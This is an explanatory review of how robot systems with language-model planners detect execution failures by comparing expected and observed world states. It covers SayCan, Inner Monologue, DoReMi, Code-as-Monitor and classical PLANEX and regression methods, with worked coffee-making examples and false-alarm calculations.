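# Detecting failures in language-model robot plans by comparing expected and observed world states

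## What it means to monitor a robot's plan

A robot that makes coffee or clears a table must carry out several actions in order, and any of them can fail. Since about 2022, many research robots have used a large language model, called a language-model planner, to turn an instruction such as "make me a coffee" into an ordered list of steps. Each step names a skill, a low-level routine such as "pick up" or "place" that moves the arm, gripper or wheels. Monitoring the plan means working out what should be true of the world at a given point if the plan is working (the expected state), comparing it with what the sensors detect (the observed state), and raising an alarm when a difference between them (a mismatch) seems to matter. The usual response to an alarm is replanning, in which the planner writes a new or repaired plan that starts from the current situation.

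### Planners, skills and open loops

The planner chooses a skill, the skill controls the robot for a few seconds, and the planner chooses again. SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues presented in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), makes each choice by multiplying two probabilities. The language model scores how sensible each skill's description is as the next step for the instruction. A value function trained by reinforcement learning estimates from the current camera image how likely the skill is to succeed, so "pick up the apple" scores low when no apple is in view. The robot runs the skill with the highest product, adds its name to the language model's prompt, and repeats until the top choice is "done".

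SayCan adds each skill's name to the prompt after running it, whether or not the skill worked. The system takes a new image before every choice, but its value functions estimate whether a skill could work from the current state, not whether the previous one did. If the robot has dropped a mug, the prompt still lists "pick up the mug" among the finished steps. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot easily react when a skill fails despite a high score. Over 101 instructions, human raters approved 84% of its plans and 74% of its executions in a mock kitchen, and 81% and 60% in a real one. So in the real kitchen, roughly a fifth of the instructions got a sound plan but failed in execution.

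Open-loop plans, which run without any check on outcomes, cope badly with disturbances. In *Evaluating Uncertainty-based Failure Detection for Closed-Loop LLM Planners*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested a robot arm on three tabletop tasks. The arm completed the tasks 70–80% of the time when undisturbed, but open-loop success fell to 0% when people moved the objects or got in the way.

The obvious remedy is to give the planner feedback on what happened. In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) did this on the SayCan kitchen robot by adding text to the planner's prompt after each skill. The text included the output of a success detector (a classifier that judges whether the skill worked) and, in the fuller version, a list of the objects present. When people deliberately made skills fail, adding both kinds of feedback raised SayCan's success rate from 12.5% to 33.3% on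 manipulation tasks, from zero to 44.4% on drawer tasks, and from zero to 75% on tasks that combined driving with handling. A person supplied the object list in these kitchen runs, so the results with both kinds of feedback reflect better perception than the robot had.

Naouali, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VLCP*, measure more cleanly how much it helps to observe the scene again during a task. Their planner is a vision-language model (one that takes images and text and answers in text) that writes short control programs for a simulated arm. In one condition it wrote a program once, at the start. In the other it observed the scene and rewrote the program every 50 steps of a 500-step episode. Everything else stayed the same, and the simulator gave the planner exact object positions in both conditions. Each task ran once, and success rose from 2 of 57 tasks (3.5%) to 20 (35.1%). The system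 has no monitor, so the planner rewrites its program on schedule whether or not anything has gone wrong. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that fresh observations help, but it doesn't test whether comparing them with an expected state adds anything.

By 2026 the planner and the skills it called on had both changed, but the division of labor between them had not. The planner is now often a vision-language model, and a single learned policy often replaces the library of separate skills. This policy is a controller that takes short commands in plain language and turns sensor data directly into motions. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes how Google's Gemini Robotics-ER models grew from reasoning models into orchestrators of such policies. But the review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) found that most systems built on these policies had no way to detect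 failures and treated a failure as the end of the task.

### A mug and a coffee machine

Suppose a robot must put a mug in a coffee machine and start it. The planner generates four steps: pick(mug), go-to(machine), place(mug, machine), press(start). Initially, the mug is on the counter, the robot is at the counter, and the gripper and machine are empty.

Automated planning has had a standard way to derive expected states since the early 1970s. Each action comes with preconditions, which must hold before it can work, and effects, which it makes true or false. If $E_{k-1}$ is the set of facts expected before step $k$, $D_k$ the facts the step makes false and $A_k$ the facts it makes true, then

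$$E_k = (E_{k-1} \setminus D_k) \cup A_k$$

and every fact that the step does not touch carries over.

| Step | Preconditions | Expected state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| pick(mug) | robot at counter, mug on counter, gripper empty | mug in gripper, robot at counter, machine empty |
| go-to(machine) | route clear | mug in gripper, robot at machine, machine empty |
| place(mug, machine) | mug in gripper, robot at machine, machine empty | mug inside machine, gripper empty, robot at machine |
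| press(start) | mug inside machine, gripper empty, robot at machine | machine on, mug inside machine, gripper empty, robot at machine |

"Mug in gripper" appears after go-to(machine) because it carries over from the pick. A monitor that checked only the effects of the latest step would leave it out.

If the mug slips while the robot is driving, the expected state has the mug in the gripper and the observed state has an empty gripper. The mismatch is plain, but monitors differ in how soon they find it. Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, describe a simulated robot that dropped a pot of water 36 seconds into a task. The first check to fail was the one on placing the pot on the stove, at 44 seconds. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, measured the effect of such delays with a simulated arm that had a 30% chance each second of dropping the block it held. SayCan finished 63%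 of pick-and-place runs. Their version of Inner Monologue, which checked at the end of each skill, finished all of them but took 4.0 seconds on average, compared with 2.7 seconds with no drops. A late check therefore mainly wastes time when the object is a block on a table, but the consequences would presumably be worse with a full mug on a long drive.

In a different run, the robot arrives with the mug and finds a cup already in the machine. Both completed skills worked. The mismatch is in "machine empty", a fact that no step so far was supposed to change and that the planner may never have written down. Liu and colleagues, who describe this case, found that the planner moved the cup away first when given an explanation of the failure, but repeated its original plan without one. The planner needed to know which fact was wrong, not just that something was wrong.

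The last fault is in perception. The arm blocks the camera's view, and the perception model reports no mug, though the mug may still be secure in the gripper. Each fact in the observed state therefore needs three possible values, true, false and unknown. A monitor with only true and false must treat an unseen mug either as missing, which raises an alarm on a healthy run, or as still held, which misses a real slip.

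Physical robots often lack a current observation of something their plan depends on. In *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026) had a language model direct a mobile robot that could not directly sense whether it was holding an object, so the planner had to keep track of that. Observations also go stale. In one long run, the robot put a box on a table without first looking at the table again, which worked because there was still room. A second sensor can settle some cases. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency*, Galanti, Shah and Dao (2026) read the width of the gripper after every grasp. If the skill reports success but the jaws have closed on nothing, their system records a failure.

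### The loop that monitors share

However different their machinery, monitors of this family go through the same five operations:

1. Obtain the expected state. It may come from written preconditions and effects, from the language model, from records of successful runs, or from a world model, which predicts future observations from current ones and the robot's actions.
2. Read the observed state, through cameras and perception models, joint encoders, touch or sound.
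3. Compare the two. The result may be a list of facts that disagree or a single number.
4. Decide whether the difference matters and whether the evidence justifies an alarm.
5. Respond: retry the skill, replan, ask a person, or stop.

*MoMaStage* (2026), a system for indoor robots that drive and handle objects, assigns each skill an expected change to the scene. It confirms simple outcomes using joint encoders, gripper width and touch, and calls a vision-language model only if those signals are inconclusive or the skill changes the scene. When the observed state matches the expected change, the next skill starts. Otherwise, the system flags a deviation and replans from the observed state, keeping completed subtasks. It reports deviations that its state description cannot express, such as an object leaving the workspace, as unrecoverable.

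Other designs combine several operations into one question. Zheng and colleagues show a vision-language model an image after each step and ask whether it matches a written description of the expected state. If the model's uncertainty is too high, the robot asks a person. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) treats success detection as a yes-or-no judgment from images and a task instruction, which leaves the expected state implicit in the instruction. This is convenient, but a "no" at the coffee machine could result from either a dropped mug or an occupied machine.

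The loop also needs a schedule. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) compared three rules for returning control from the policy to the planner: after a fixed interval, when a success detector reports completion, or after a duration that the planner predicts in advance. The success detector performed consistently well, and moderate detection errors did little harm, though large errors hurt performance. However, it read the simulator's internal state, which a real robot cannot do. Predicted durations performed worst, probably because the policy's timing varies too much. For fixed intervals, they recommend about 4–8 seconds.

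A robot that checks only between actions can be late to detect a problem that arises during a long one. In simulation tests by Lima and colleagues, a field robot could keep driving away from its charger after the battery ran low, because it polled for events only once the drive was over. Checking during an action can instead cause false alarms, because halfway through place(mug, machine) the mug is not yet in the machine even though nothing is wrong. *ProLoop* (2026) therefore distinguishes ongoing, deviated and completed execution.

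### Counting a monitor's mistakes

A false alarm is an alarm raised when execution is in fact going well. A missed fault is a real failure for which no alarm comes. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real faults that raise an alarm. Here are invented counts for 200 runs of the coffee task:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Real fault (40 runs) | 30 correct alarms | 10 missed faults |
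| Run going well (160 runs) | 16 false alarms | 144 runs correctly left alone |

Precision is 30 out of 46 alarms, or 65%. Recall is 30 out of 40 failed runs, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is 16 out of 160 healthy runs, or 10%.

Precision depends heavily on how common faults are. If the robot completes 1,600 healthy runs instead of 160, with the same monitor and the same 40 faults, the monitor raises 160 false alarms and its precision drops to 16%. Many experiments inject faults on purpose, so their precision figures are probably higher than they would be for a reliable robot in ordinary use.

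It also matters whether a rate is per check or per run. A monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check sounds good, but if it checks five times a second, a ten-second skill gives it 50 chances. If the errors were independent, about 39% of healthy skills would set off at least one alarm. (Errors in neighboring video frames tend to come together, so the real figure should be lower.)

Huang and colleagues observed that a success detector causes extra retries when it wrongly reports failure, and leaves the planner working from incorrect information about the world when it wrongly reports success. They call the first error a "false negative" and the second a "false positive" because their detector tests for success; the labels are reversed for a monitor that tests for faults.

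All such rates describe performance under the conditions of the test. Out-of-distribution conditions differ from the data used to train or calibrate a model or monitor, although Sinha, Sharma and colleagues note in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) that the field has no generally agreed precise definition. For monitoring, it helps to distinguish three cases. The objects or rooms may be new, such as a glass mug or a stranger's kitchen instead of the lab. The sensor conditions may be new, as when a vision model trained on daytime images has to work at night. Or the kind of fault may be new, such as a jammed machine door when nobody has written a condition about doors. An unfamiliar kitchen can trigger alarms even when the robot is working properly, and the jammed door can go undetected. Novelty is also different from incompetence, since a model can fail on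 a rare input from the distribution it was trained on.

### Three questions about one plan

Monitoring a robot's plan can mean checking whether the robot is following the plan, whether the plan is still workable, or whether it was right to begin with. Comparing expected and observed states bears most directly on the first question, but it is easy to read the result as an answer to all three.

The slipped mug and the occupied machine are different kinds of failure. When the mug slips, the robot has departed from the plan, but the plan may still work once the robot picks the mug up again. If a cup is already in the machine, the plan no longer works even though the robot has followed it exactly. Problems can also arise in the robot's own body. *Body-Grounded Replanning for Physically Adaptive Manipulation* (2026) deals with arms that make correct progress on a task while the effort in a joint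 becomes excessive or the joint nears its limit. A monitor that tracks only facts about mugs and machines would find no mismatch until the arm stopped.

Observed states can match the expected ones at every step even when the plan itself is wrong. In one of the cases from Liu and colleagues, the robot put a pot of water on the fourth burner but turned on the second, and every step succeeded. If every subgoal was met but the task still failed, their method examines the plan for errors. This requires a separate statement of the goal, which in this case is a pot of water on a burner that is on. A coffee plan that left out filling the water tank would likewise pass all four checks in the table above.

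## Deciding which mismatches matter to a plan

A mismatch doesn't always prevent a plan from working. If someone moves the sugar bowl while the robot is carrying the mug, the planner's description of the world becomes inaccurate, but the robot can still make the coffee. Researchers in symbolic planning, where a program reasons over explicit lists of facts, worked out how to separate harmless mismatches from damaging ones decades before language-model planners existed.

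### Shakey and its kernels

The Stanford Research Institute developed the robot Shakey between 1966 and 1972. Shakey was an electronics rack on wheels, with no arm, that moved among large painted blocks in half a dozen rooms (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, *Shakey*, 2017). Its planner, STRIPS, stored the state of the world as logical statements. The expected-state formula in the previous section comes from the way STRIPS described actions.

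*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) rejects replanning after every step as too inefficient, although it would handle most surprises. It instead uses PLANEX, a program introduced in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971). For each point in the plan, PLANEX computes a kernel, which is the set of facts that must already hold for the remaining steps to run and reach the goal. Before every action, it checks the kernels in reverse order, starting with the goal, and carries out the step that belongs to the first kernel that holds. PLANEX can therefore skip steps that have become unnecessary and repeat steps that failed. It calls the STRIPS planner for a new plan only if no kernel holds.

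Fikes traced the method through a task in which Shakey had to push three boxes together. Its model of the rooms had three errors: it did not show that the first box was already next to the second, it omitted a box that stood in the way, and it marked a closed door as open. In his scenario, the robot bumps into the unlisted box, adds it to the model and tries again by another route. Once the robot has found the first box, PLANEX drops the step that would have pushed it. Only the closed door leaves every kernel false, and STRIPS then finds a route through two other doors.

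Reacting to every mismatch is still wasteful, even though computers are much faster now. In *Execution Monitoring*, Fritz (2005) explains that most mismatches outside toy problems are harmless because measured quantities often differ slightly from predictions and many outside events have nothing to do with the task. Deleting the irrelevant facts from the model wouldn't solve the problem, because some of them matter in other situations.

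In simulation, Borrajo and Veloso (2024), in *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis*, compared two responses to unexpected changes. The baseline replanned whenever the perceived state differed from the expected one. In one task, the robot noticed five new objects after every action. Borrajo and Veloso's method monitored facts that one action in the plan produces and a later action or the goal needs. If such a fact came true early, for instance because someone handed the robot an object, the method cut the steps that were no longer needed. Only the baseline ran into the time limits, which it did twice. Ignoring most changes saved planning time, but the resulting plans tended to be slightly longer, with 110 actions against the baseline's 103 in one of the largest problems.

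### Working backwards from the goal

Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality during Execution*, generalize the idea behind kernels to other planners and richer descriptions of actions. They work backwards from the goal through the remaining actions to find what must be true before each one, an operation called regression. The monitor checks the conditions for continuing against the observed state and calls for a new plan only if they fail.

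In STRIPS, one backward step is simple. To find out what must hold before action $a$ so that fact $f$ holds after it:

$$R_a(f) = \begin{cases} \text{false} & \text{if } a \text{ deletes } f \\ \text{true} & \text{if } a \text{ adds } f \\ f & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

"False" means that the fact cannot hold after the action, whatever was the case before. "True" means that the action supplies the fact, so nothing has to hold in advance. Let $N_k$ be the set of facts needed just before step $k$, $P_k$ the preconditions of that step and $A_k$, as before, the facts it adds. As long as the step deletes nothing in $N_{k+1}$,

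$$N_k = P_k \cup (N_{k+1} \setminus A_k)$$

The coffee task has the goal "machine on, mug inside machine". Pressing the button supplies "machine on", so that fact drops out, and the preconditions of press(start) come in. Placing the mug then supplies "mug inside machine" and "gripper empty", and so on back to the start:

| Just before | Facts the rest of the plan needs |
|---|---|
| press(start) | mug inside machine, gripper empty, robot at machine |
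| place(mug, machine) | mug in gripper, robot at machine, machine empty |
| go-to(machine) | mug in gripper, machine empty, route clear |
| pick(mug) | mug on counter, robot at counter, gripper empty, machine empty, route clear |

Suppose the robot has just picked up the mug, and someone nudges the robot away from the counter. The expected state after pick(mug) includes "robot at counter", so there is a mismatch. But the row for go-to(machine) doesn't contain that fact, because the robot can set off from wherever it is, so the monitor doesn't flag the mismatch and the robot continues to the machine.

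Suppose someone puts a cup in the machine at the same moment. The row includes "machine empty", so it no longer holds, even though the robot won't use the machine for another two steps. No other row holds either, so the plan cannot continue from any point and the monitor triggers replanning. If a camera can see the machine from the counter, this happens before the robot makes a wasted trip.

A mug that slips out of the gripper and lands upright on the counter is less serious. The row for go-to(machine) fails, but the row for pick(mug) holds again, so the robot repeats the pick. If the mug falls on the floor, no row holds and the robot needs a new plan.

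The table also shows that before driving off, the robot needs to check its gripper, the machine and the route, and can ignore everything else in the kitchen.

Fritz pointed out a weakness in how PLANEX repeats failed steps. If an action never has its listed effect, perhaps because the gripper is too weak for this mug, the same kernel is true at every check and the robot tries the same step forever. Regression cannot detect this because it assumes the listed effects are correct.

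### From a working plan to the best plan

A plan can still work after another plan has become better. Fritz and McIlraith extended regression to detect this. Their planner compares partial plans by the cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost that is never too high. When it finds the best plan, it keeps the alternatives it had set aside, including those that were impossible at the time. It stores formulas that give the value of the chosen plan and of each alternative in terms of the facts at the current step. After a mismatch, the monitor recalculates only the formulas that contain a changed fact, and triggers replanning if an alternative is now possible and has a lower cost than the chosen plan.

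Their example is a shopping trip with a choice of two markets. Suppose, using invented numbers, that driving to the first market costs 10 and each item there costs 3, while driving to the second costs 20 and each item costs 2. For five items, the first market is cheaper, at 25 against 30. If the order grows to 15 items while the shopper is getting ready, the totals become 55 and 50. The original plan would still get all the items, but it would no longer be the cheapest. The monitor ignores a price change at a third market that appears in none of the stored formulas, because that change can't affect the choice.

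Fritz and McIlraith tested this on nine shopping problems by changing one quantity or one true-or-false fact at a time, which gave 2,574 cases. Checking the formulas was on average 209 times as fast as replanning from scratch, and slower in only eight cases. The monitor found the plan still optimal in 1,785 cases and no longer workable in 105. In the other 684, it flagged the plan for replanning because an alternative might have become better, but in 340 of these the original plan was still the best.

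As a rough comparison, a monitor that raises an alarm at every mismatch would have been right in 449 of the 2,574 cases, a precision of 17%. Their monitor raised 789 alarms and was right in the same 449 cases, a precision of 57%. It missed nothing, and they prove that it never will if the model and the observed state are correct. The false alarms arise because the stored estimates can make an alternative look better than it would turn out to be, and ruling this out would take more planning. Only 4% of the changes broke the plan. These percentages depend on which facts the experimenters changed, so they would be different in a kitchen.

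### When one bad result proves little

Real robot skills succeed only some of the time, which the discussion so far has left out. If a grasp is expected to succeed in 90% of attempts, one failure is little evidence that the figure is wrong. The robot should still try again to pick up the mug, but the planner has little reason to change its estimate of how often grasps succeed.

Mendoza, Veloso and Simmons (2015), in *Plan execution monitoring through detection of unmet expectations about action outcomes*, built a monitor that compares the planner's probability distribution over each action's outcomes with what actually happens. It looks for circumstances in which the outcomes, taken together, depart from the predictions by more than chance would explain. For example, if the planner predicted a 90% success rate for grasps but four out of six failed at one end of the counter, the probability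 of at least four failures under that prediction would be about 0.1%.

The monitor has to find for itself the regions where mismatches cluster, such as one end of a counter. *Adaptation from Sparse Observations through Detection and Correction of Model Anomalies* (Mendoza, 2015) describes FARO, an algorithm that searches for such regions. It treats each attempt as a point defined by features such as the robot's position and speed, and fits shapes such as ellipsoids around the points whose outcomes are jointly least likely. A search over many regions will sometimes find unlikely outcomes that cluster by chance, so the most suspicious region also has to pass a statistical test. For a simulated spacecraft landing, *Regions of Inaccurate Modeling for Robot Anomaly Detection and Model Correction* (Mendoza, 2017) set the test's threshold using landings known to be normal.

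He illustrates the problem with a robot that putts golf balls across a field with a bump too small to see. Any single miss could be chance, but misses are more common among shots taken from behind the bump. The same approach let CoBots, service robots that drive around a university building, detect that they were moving incorrectly in one corridor and that their wheels were starting to fail in turns. When the monitor finds such a region, it corrects the planner's predictions only there.

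This approach detects errors in the model of an action, which regression assumes is correct, and it could in principle break the endless loop that Fritz described. However, it needs several attempts under similar conditions. A household robot that encounters a new kind of mug once a month would take a long time to produce a significant result.

### What a language-model planner leaves out

Fikes's method guarantees success only if the actions have their listed effects and the robot has the right facts about the current state. Work on symbolic planners largely assumed that the second condition held. Wilkins (1984), in *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, assumes that new information reaches the monitor as ready-made logical statements, and Fritz and McIlraith likewise assume that another component supplies the actual state. On a robot with cameras, that component makes mistakes, whichever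 planner produced the plan.

With a language-model planner, the first assumption, that correct action models are available, no longer holds. STRIPS needed preconditions and effects to produce a plan, so the monitor could reuse them. A language model can write "pick, go-to, place, press" without listing any effects, so someone has to supply the preconditions and effects for regression separately.

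The language model can also write the preconditions, but regression then carries its errors back to earlier steps. Suppose it leaves "machine empty" out of the preconditions for place(mug, machine). The fact is then missing from that row of the table and from both earlier rows, so the monitor misses a cup in the machine at every point where a warning would have helped. If the model adds a false precondition such as "counter dry", no action makes it true, so it stays in every row back to the start and a wet patch on the counter would cause a false alarm.

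Hand-written lists also have gaps, because it is impossible to state every condition an action depends on. John McCarthy named this the qualification problem in 1977. Engineers can still test and correct a fixed list for each skill, and every later plan benefits. A language model that writes new conditions for each plan can leave out something different each time.

### Expectations that a designer chooses

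In current work on hierarchical planning, people still write the lists, but the lists are shorter. A hierarchical planner uses recipes written by people to break a large task into smaller ones until it reaches actions the robot can carry out. Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, let the designer include expectations in the definition of an action, as pairs of a variable and its predicted value. The planner fills in the values, and the monitor compares them with the actual state after the action. Effects that the designer left out cannot cause an alarm. The designer thus does some of the filtering that regression would otherwise do, but unlike regression, the designer's choices don't adapt to what the rest of a particular plan requires.

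The system was tested in a simulated sea rescue. A boat that holds two people searches the coasts of nine islands for 18 survivors, while waves can knock passengers overboard. At its base, the boat compares the number of people it delivers with the number expected. If some are missing, one version goes back to search the area it surveyed last, while the other continues its mission. With unlimited time, the first version saved many more people when waves covered at least 10% of the map, though it took longer. With a limit of 1,000 time steps, the two did almost equally well, and the first had a small advantage only in the roughest seas.

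The experiment measures how much responding to a mismatch helps, but not detection errors, since the simulator supplies the exact state. It also shows that checking only the effects of the latest action can delay detection. Regression would keep "survivors aboard" among the facts the plan still needs for the whole trip home, so a boat that could count its passengers on the way would detect a loss much closer to where it happened.

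In a second simulation, wind sometimes stopped a slow aircraft from entering the next square of a grid. Each time, the monitor detected that the aircraft hadn't moved, and the system made a new plan. PLANEX would presumably have found that the same move was still the right one and repeated it.

Rizzo and colleagues also suggest adding ChatHTN to this design. ChatHTN is an earlier planner that uses ChatGPT to break down a task when no human-written method fits. The language model would propose steps, and the designer's action definitions could still supply the expected state.

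## DoReMi, where the planner writes conditions and a vision model checks them

DoReMi gets its expected state from the language model that writes the plan. With each step, the planner also writes a few conditions, such as "robot is holding box", and a vision-language model checks them against camera images while the robot moves. In an early version from 2023, Guo and colleagues took the conditions from templates written by people instead. Picking up an object added "robot holding object" to the list of conditions, and putting it down replaced that with "object on surface", much as STRIPS actions add and delete facts.

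### The algorithm

The whole method fits in a dozen lines of pseudocode:

1. Start with an empty list of skills and set the step counter to 1.
2. Repeat everything below until the planner chooses "done".
3. Choose the skill that the language model rates most probable, given the instruction and the steps so far. Then let the model continue writing after the word "Constraint:", which produces the conditions.
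4. Add the skill and its conditions to the prompt.
5. Start the skill. Every 0.2 seconds while it runs, ask the vision-language model whether each condition holds.
6. If any answer is "no", add the violated condition to the prompt and abort the skill.
7. Add 1 to the counter and return to the planner, whether the skill finished or not.

There is no separate replanning procedure. After an alarm, the planner chooses its next step as usual, but with the violation in its prompt.

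The conditions the planner writes with one step apply during the next. In the coffee task, the planner would write "robot is holding mug" when it chose pick(mug), and the monitor would check this during go-to(machine). If the mug slipped, the monitor would answer "no", the robot would stop driving, and the planner would probably choose pick(mug) again.

Guo and colleagues describe a longer example in which an arm stacks a brown, a red and a green block. For the step of picking up the green block, the planner writes two conditions: the robot is holding the green block, and the red block is on the brown one. While the arm is placing the green block, the checker detects that the red block has come off, which a monitor that checked only the grip on the green block would have missed. The planner then has the arm put the red block back and stack the green one on top.

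Unlike the regression method in the previous section, DoReMi doesn't calculate whether the remaining steps need a condition. It therefore interrupts the robot when the vision model answers "no" about a condition that no longer matters, just as it would if the robot dropped a mug.

### Why yes-or-no questions are easier, and what they miss

The monitor asks the vision-language model about specific conditions instead of asking it to describe the scene and passing the description to the planner. A description such as "a robot arm above some colored blocks" is accurate whether or not the red block has slipped, and frequent descriptions would fill up the planner's prompt. A question about one condition directs the model to the relevant fact, and the model only has to choose between two words. BLIP-2, the model used in the revised version, took less than 0.1 seconds per question.

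The monitor checks only the conditions the planner lists, so it can miss other problems. The examples in DoReMi's prompt mostly concern things the robot has already achieved, plus "no obstacle in front". A planner that followed them would probably write "robot is holding mug" for the drive to the coffee machine, but not "machine empty". A cup in the machine would then cause no alarm, even in full view of the camera, whereas an open description of the scene might mention it. The checker also has no "unknown" output for when the arm hides the mug.

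The conditions the planner writes are mostly sensible. Five people rated them, and a condition passed if at least four judged it admissible. The pass rate was 98% for 83 skills from the experiments and 94% for 50 others, such as opening a fridge. The vision-language model gave the same answer to the planner's conditions and to hand-written ones 97% of the time. Neither test measures how often the planner leaves out a condition it needs.

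### Dropped blocks and collapsing towers

The main experiments used a simulated arm with a suction gripper. In the pick-and-place task, the arm could drop its block at random. In the stacking task, random errors of up to 3 cm in placing each block could also topple the tower. Each setting had 48 episodes, 12 for each of four random seeds.

In the pick-and-place runs described earlier, with a 30% chance of a drop each second, drops delayed Inner Monologue by 1.3 seconds on average. DoReMi also finished every run, but drops delayed it by only 0.6 seconds, so frequent checks removed about half of the delay.

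The differences in success were larger in the hardest stacking setting:

| System | When it checks | Source of feedback | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | never | none | 21% |
| Inner Monologue | end of each skill | vision-language model | 34% |
| DoReMi | every 0.2 seconds | vision-language model | 55% |
| Inner Monologue with perfect feedback | end of each skill | simulator | 64% |

DoReMi leads the ordinary Inner Monologue by about ten episodes out of 48. This gap is probably not due to chance, but that possibility isn't negligible. The early version of the paper reported a narrower gap, 50% for DoReMi against 42% for Inner Monologue.

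In the last row, perfect feedback at the end of each skill did at least as well as imperfect feedback five times a second, which suggests that accuracy matters more than speed when a tower collapses. But perfect feedback didn't make pick-and-place any faster, because news of a drop still arrived only after the arm had finished its motion. Frequent checks partly make up for an unreliable checker. If the vision-language model misses a collapse when a skill ends, Inner Monologue plans its next step from the wrong state, while DoReMi checks again 0.2 seconds later.

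Guo and colleagues also derive how much time late checks waste. Suppose faults occur at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per second, a skill lasts $\mu$ seconds on average with variance $\sigma^2$, and a frequent monitor takes $\Delta t$ seconds to notice a fault. The expected extra time lost by waiting until the skill ends is

$$\frac{\lambda(\mu^2+\sigma^2)}{2} - \lambda\mu\,\Delta t$$

The loss grows with the square of the duration because a longer skill has more chances to go wrong and leaves more time to waste after each fault. With one drop every 50 seconds on average and a monitor that reacts in 0.2 seconds, a skill that always lasts 10 seconds loses about 1 second, and one that always lasts 40 seconds loses about 16 seconds. The formula assumes that the monitor catches every fault and never raises a false alarm.

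The early version also tested a simulated humanoid on longer skills, with 60 episodes per setting. In one task, the humanoid carried a box between tables, with a 4% chance each second of dropping it. SayCan succeeded in 43% of episodes, Inner Monologue in 82% and DoReMi in 88%. DoReMi took 43 seconds on average and Inner Monologue took 57, but failed episodes counted as 90 seconds, so these averages reflect success rate as well as speed.

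In the other humanoid task, the robot had to walk forward through unexpected obstacles. In the densest setting, SayCan and Inner Monologue both had a 40% success rate, while DoReMi had 90%. Walking forward was a single skill, so a check at the end of it came too late to avoid a collision.

### From one wrong "no" to a false alarm

Guo and colleagues counted the checker's correct and incorrect verdicts in 16 stacking settings. Their labels treat "no violation" as the positive result. Relabeled to match the definitions used here and added together, the counts are:

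| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Condition violated | 560 | 28 |
| Condition satisfied | 45 | 3,253 |

That gives a precision of 93%, a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. In one setting with no drops and small placement errors, no condition was violated, so all four of the checker's alarms were false.

The error rates in the table probably reflect something closer to one verdict per skill than one per check. The undisturbed setting produced 150 verdicts in 48 episodes, about three per episode, while a 7.2-second episode has room for 36 checks.

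Errors in single checks add up quickly. A 1% chance of a wrong "no" at each check gives a 39% chance of at least one during a ten-second skill, if the errors are independent. Every additional condition adds more chances. For $m$ conditions, $N$ checks and an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per answer, the probability of a false alarm is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^{mN}$$

With three conditions, 50 checks and a 1% error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 78%. A planner that writes a longer list to avoid missing faults therefore causes more false alarms. Adding a second detector can have the same effect. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports a test in which combining a vision-language model with a detector of erratic behavior caught every failure but increased false alarms to 13%.

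One remedy is to require several "no" answers in a row. For a single condition, with a check every 0.2 seconds and the same 1% error rate:

| "No" answers required in a row | False alarm during a ten-second skill | Time from a real fault to the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | up to 0.2 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.2–0.4 seconds |
| 4 | below 0.0001% | 0.6–0.8 seconds |

The last column assumes that the checker recognizes a real fault every time. If it does so in only 70% of checks, getting four "no" answers in a row takes about two seconds on average, compared with 0.2 seconds for a single "no". That delay hardly matters for a mug lying on the floor, but it could be too long when someone steps in front of a moving robot. The false-alarm figures are also too optimistic because they assume independent errors. If the arm blocks the camera for a full second, the checker may wrongly answer "no"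 five times in a row, which would cause a false alarm even under a rule that requires four.

DoReMi's pseudocode stops the robot at the vision model's first "no", but in the early version's experiments, the humanoid stopped only after four consecutive images, taken 0.1 seconds apart, showed the same violation. The arm experiments pooled four images in a similar way. In a separate test with a 15% chance of a drop each second and the largest placement errors, pooling delayed detection but prevented enough mistakes to raise success from 33% to 44% and cut the average time from 41 to 29 seconds. Part of that time saving came from counting failed runs as 60 seconds.

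### Code-as-Monitor replaces the questions with a program

In 2023, vision-language models were weak at judging distances and angles from a single image. *Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a model to write the conditions and an ordinary program to check them repeatedly.

At the start of each subgoal, GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, writes one list of conditions that must hold throughout the subgoal and another of conditions that must hold at its end. If the robot is moving a pan of bread to the stove, the bread must stay in the pan, and the pan must end up above the stove. A second model then marks the relevant objects or parts in images from two cameras. The system uses depth measurements to convert the marked areas into a few 3D points, which it joins into lines or surfaces. Finally, GPT-4o writes a short program that takes the positions of these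 points and returns a pass or a fail, with a reason. For the pan, the program might calculate the tilt and fail anything over 15°.

While the robot moves, a tracking model follows the points and the program runs continuously, without further calls to GPT-4o. The same positions always give the same result, so varying answers from GPT-4o can't cause a false alarm during the run, though tracking errors still can. The program can detect a tilting pan before the bread falls out, and it can use the history of the points to check that something has moved exactly 2 cm.

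Zhou and colleagues compared Code-as-Monitor with a version of DoReMi in which GPT-4o replaced both the original planner and the original checker. They ran 60 episodes in each stacking setting. With a 30% chance of a drop at each step, DoReMi succeeded in 77% of episodes and took 34 seconds on average, while Code-as-Monitor succeeded in 88% and took 25 seconds. With placement errors of up to 3 cm, DoReMi succeeded in 40% and Code-as-Monitor in 63%. The times exclude GPT-4o's response time, so DoReMi wasn't slower merely because it queried the model more often. In one run, DoReMi wrongly detected that the green block had come off the red one and repeated a step that had already worked.

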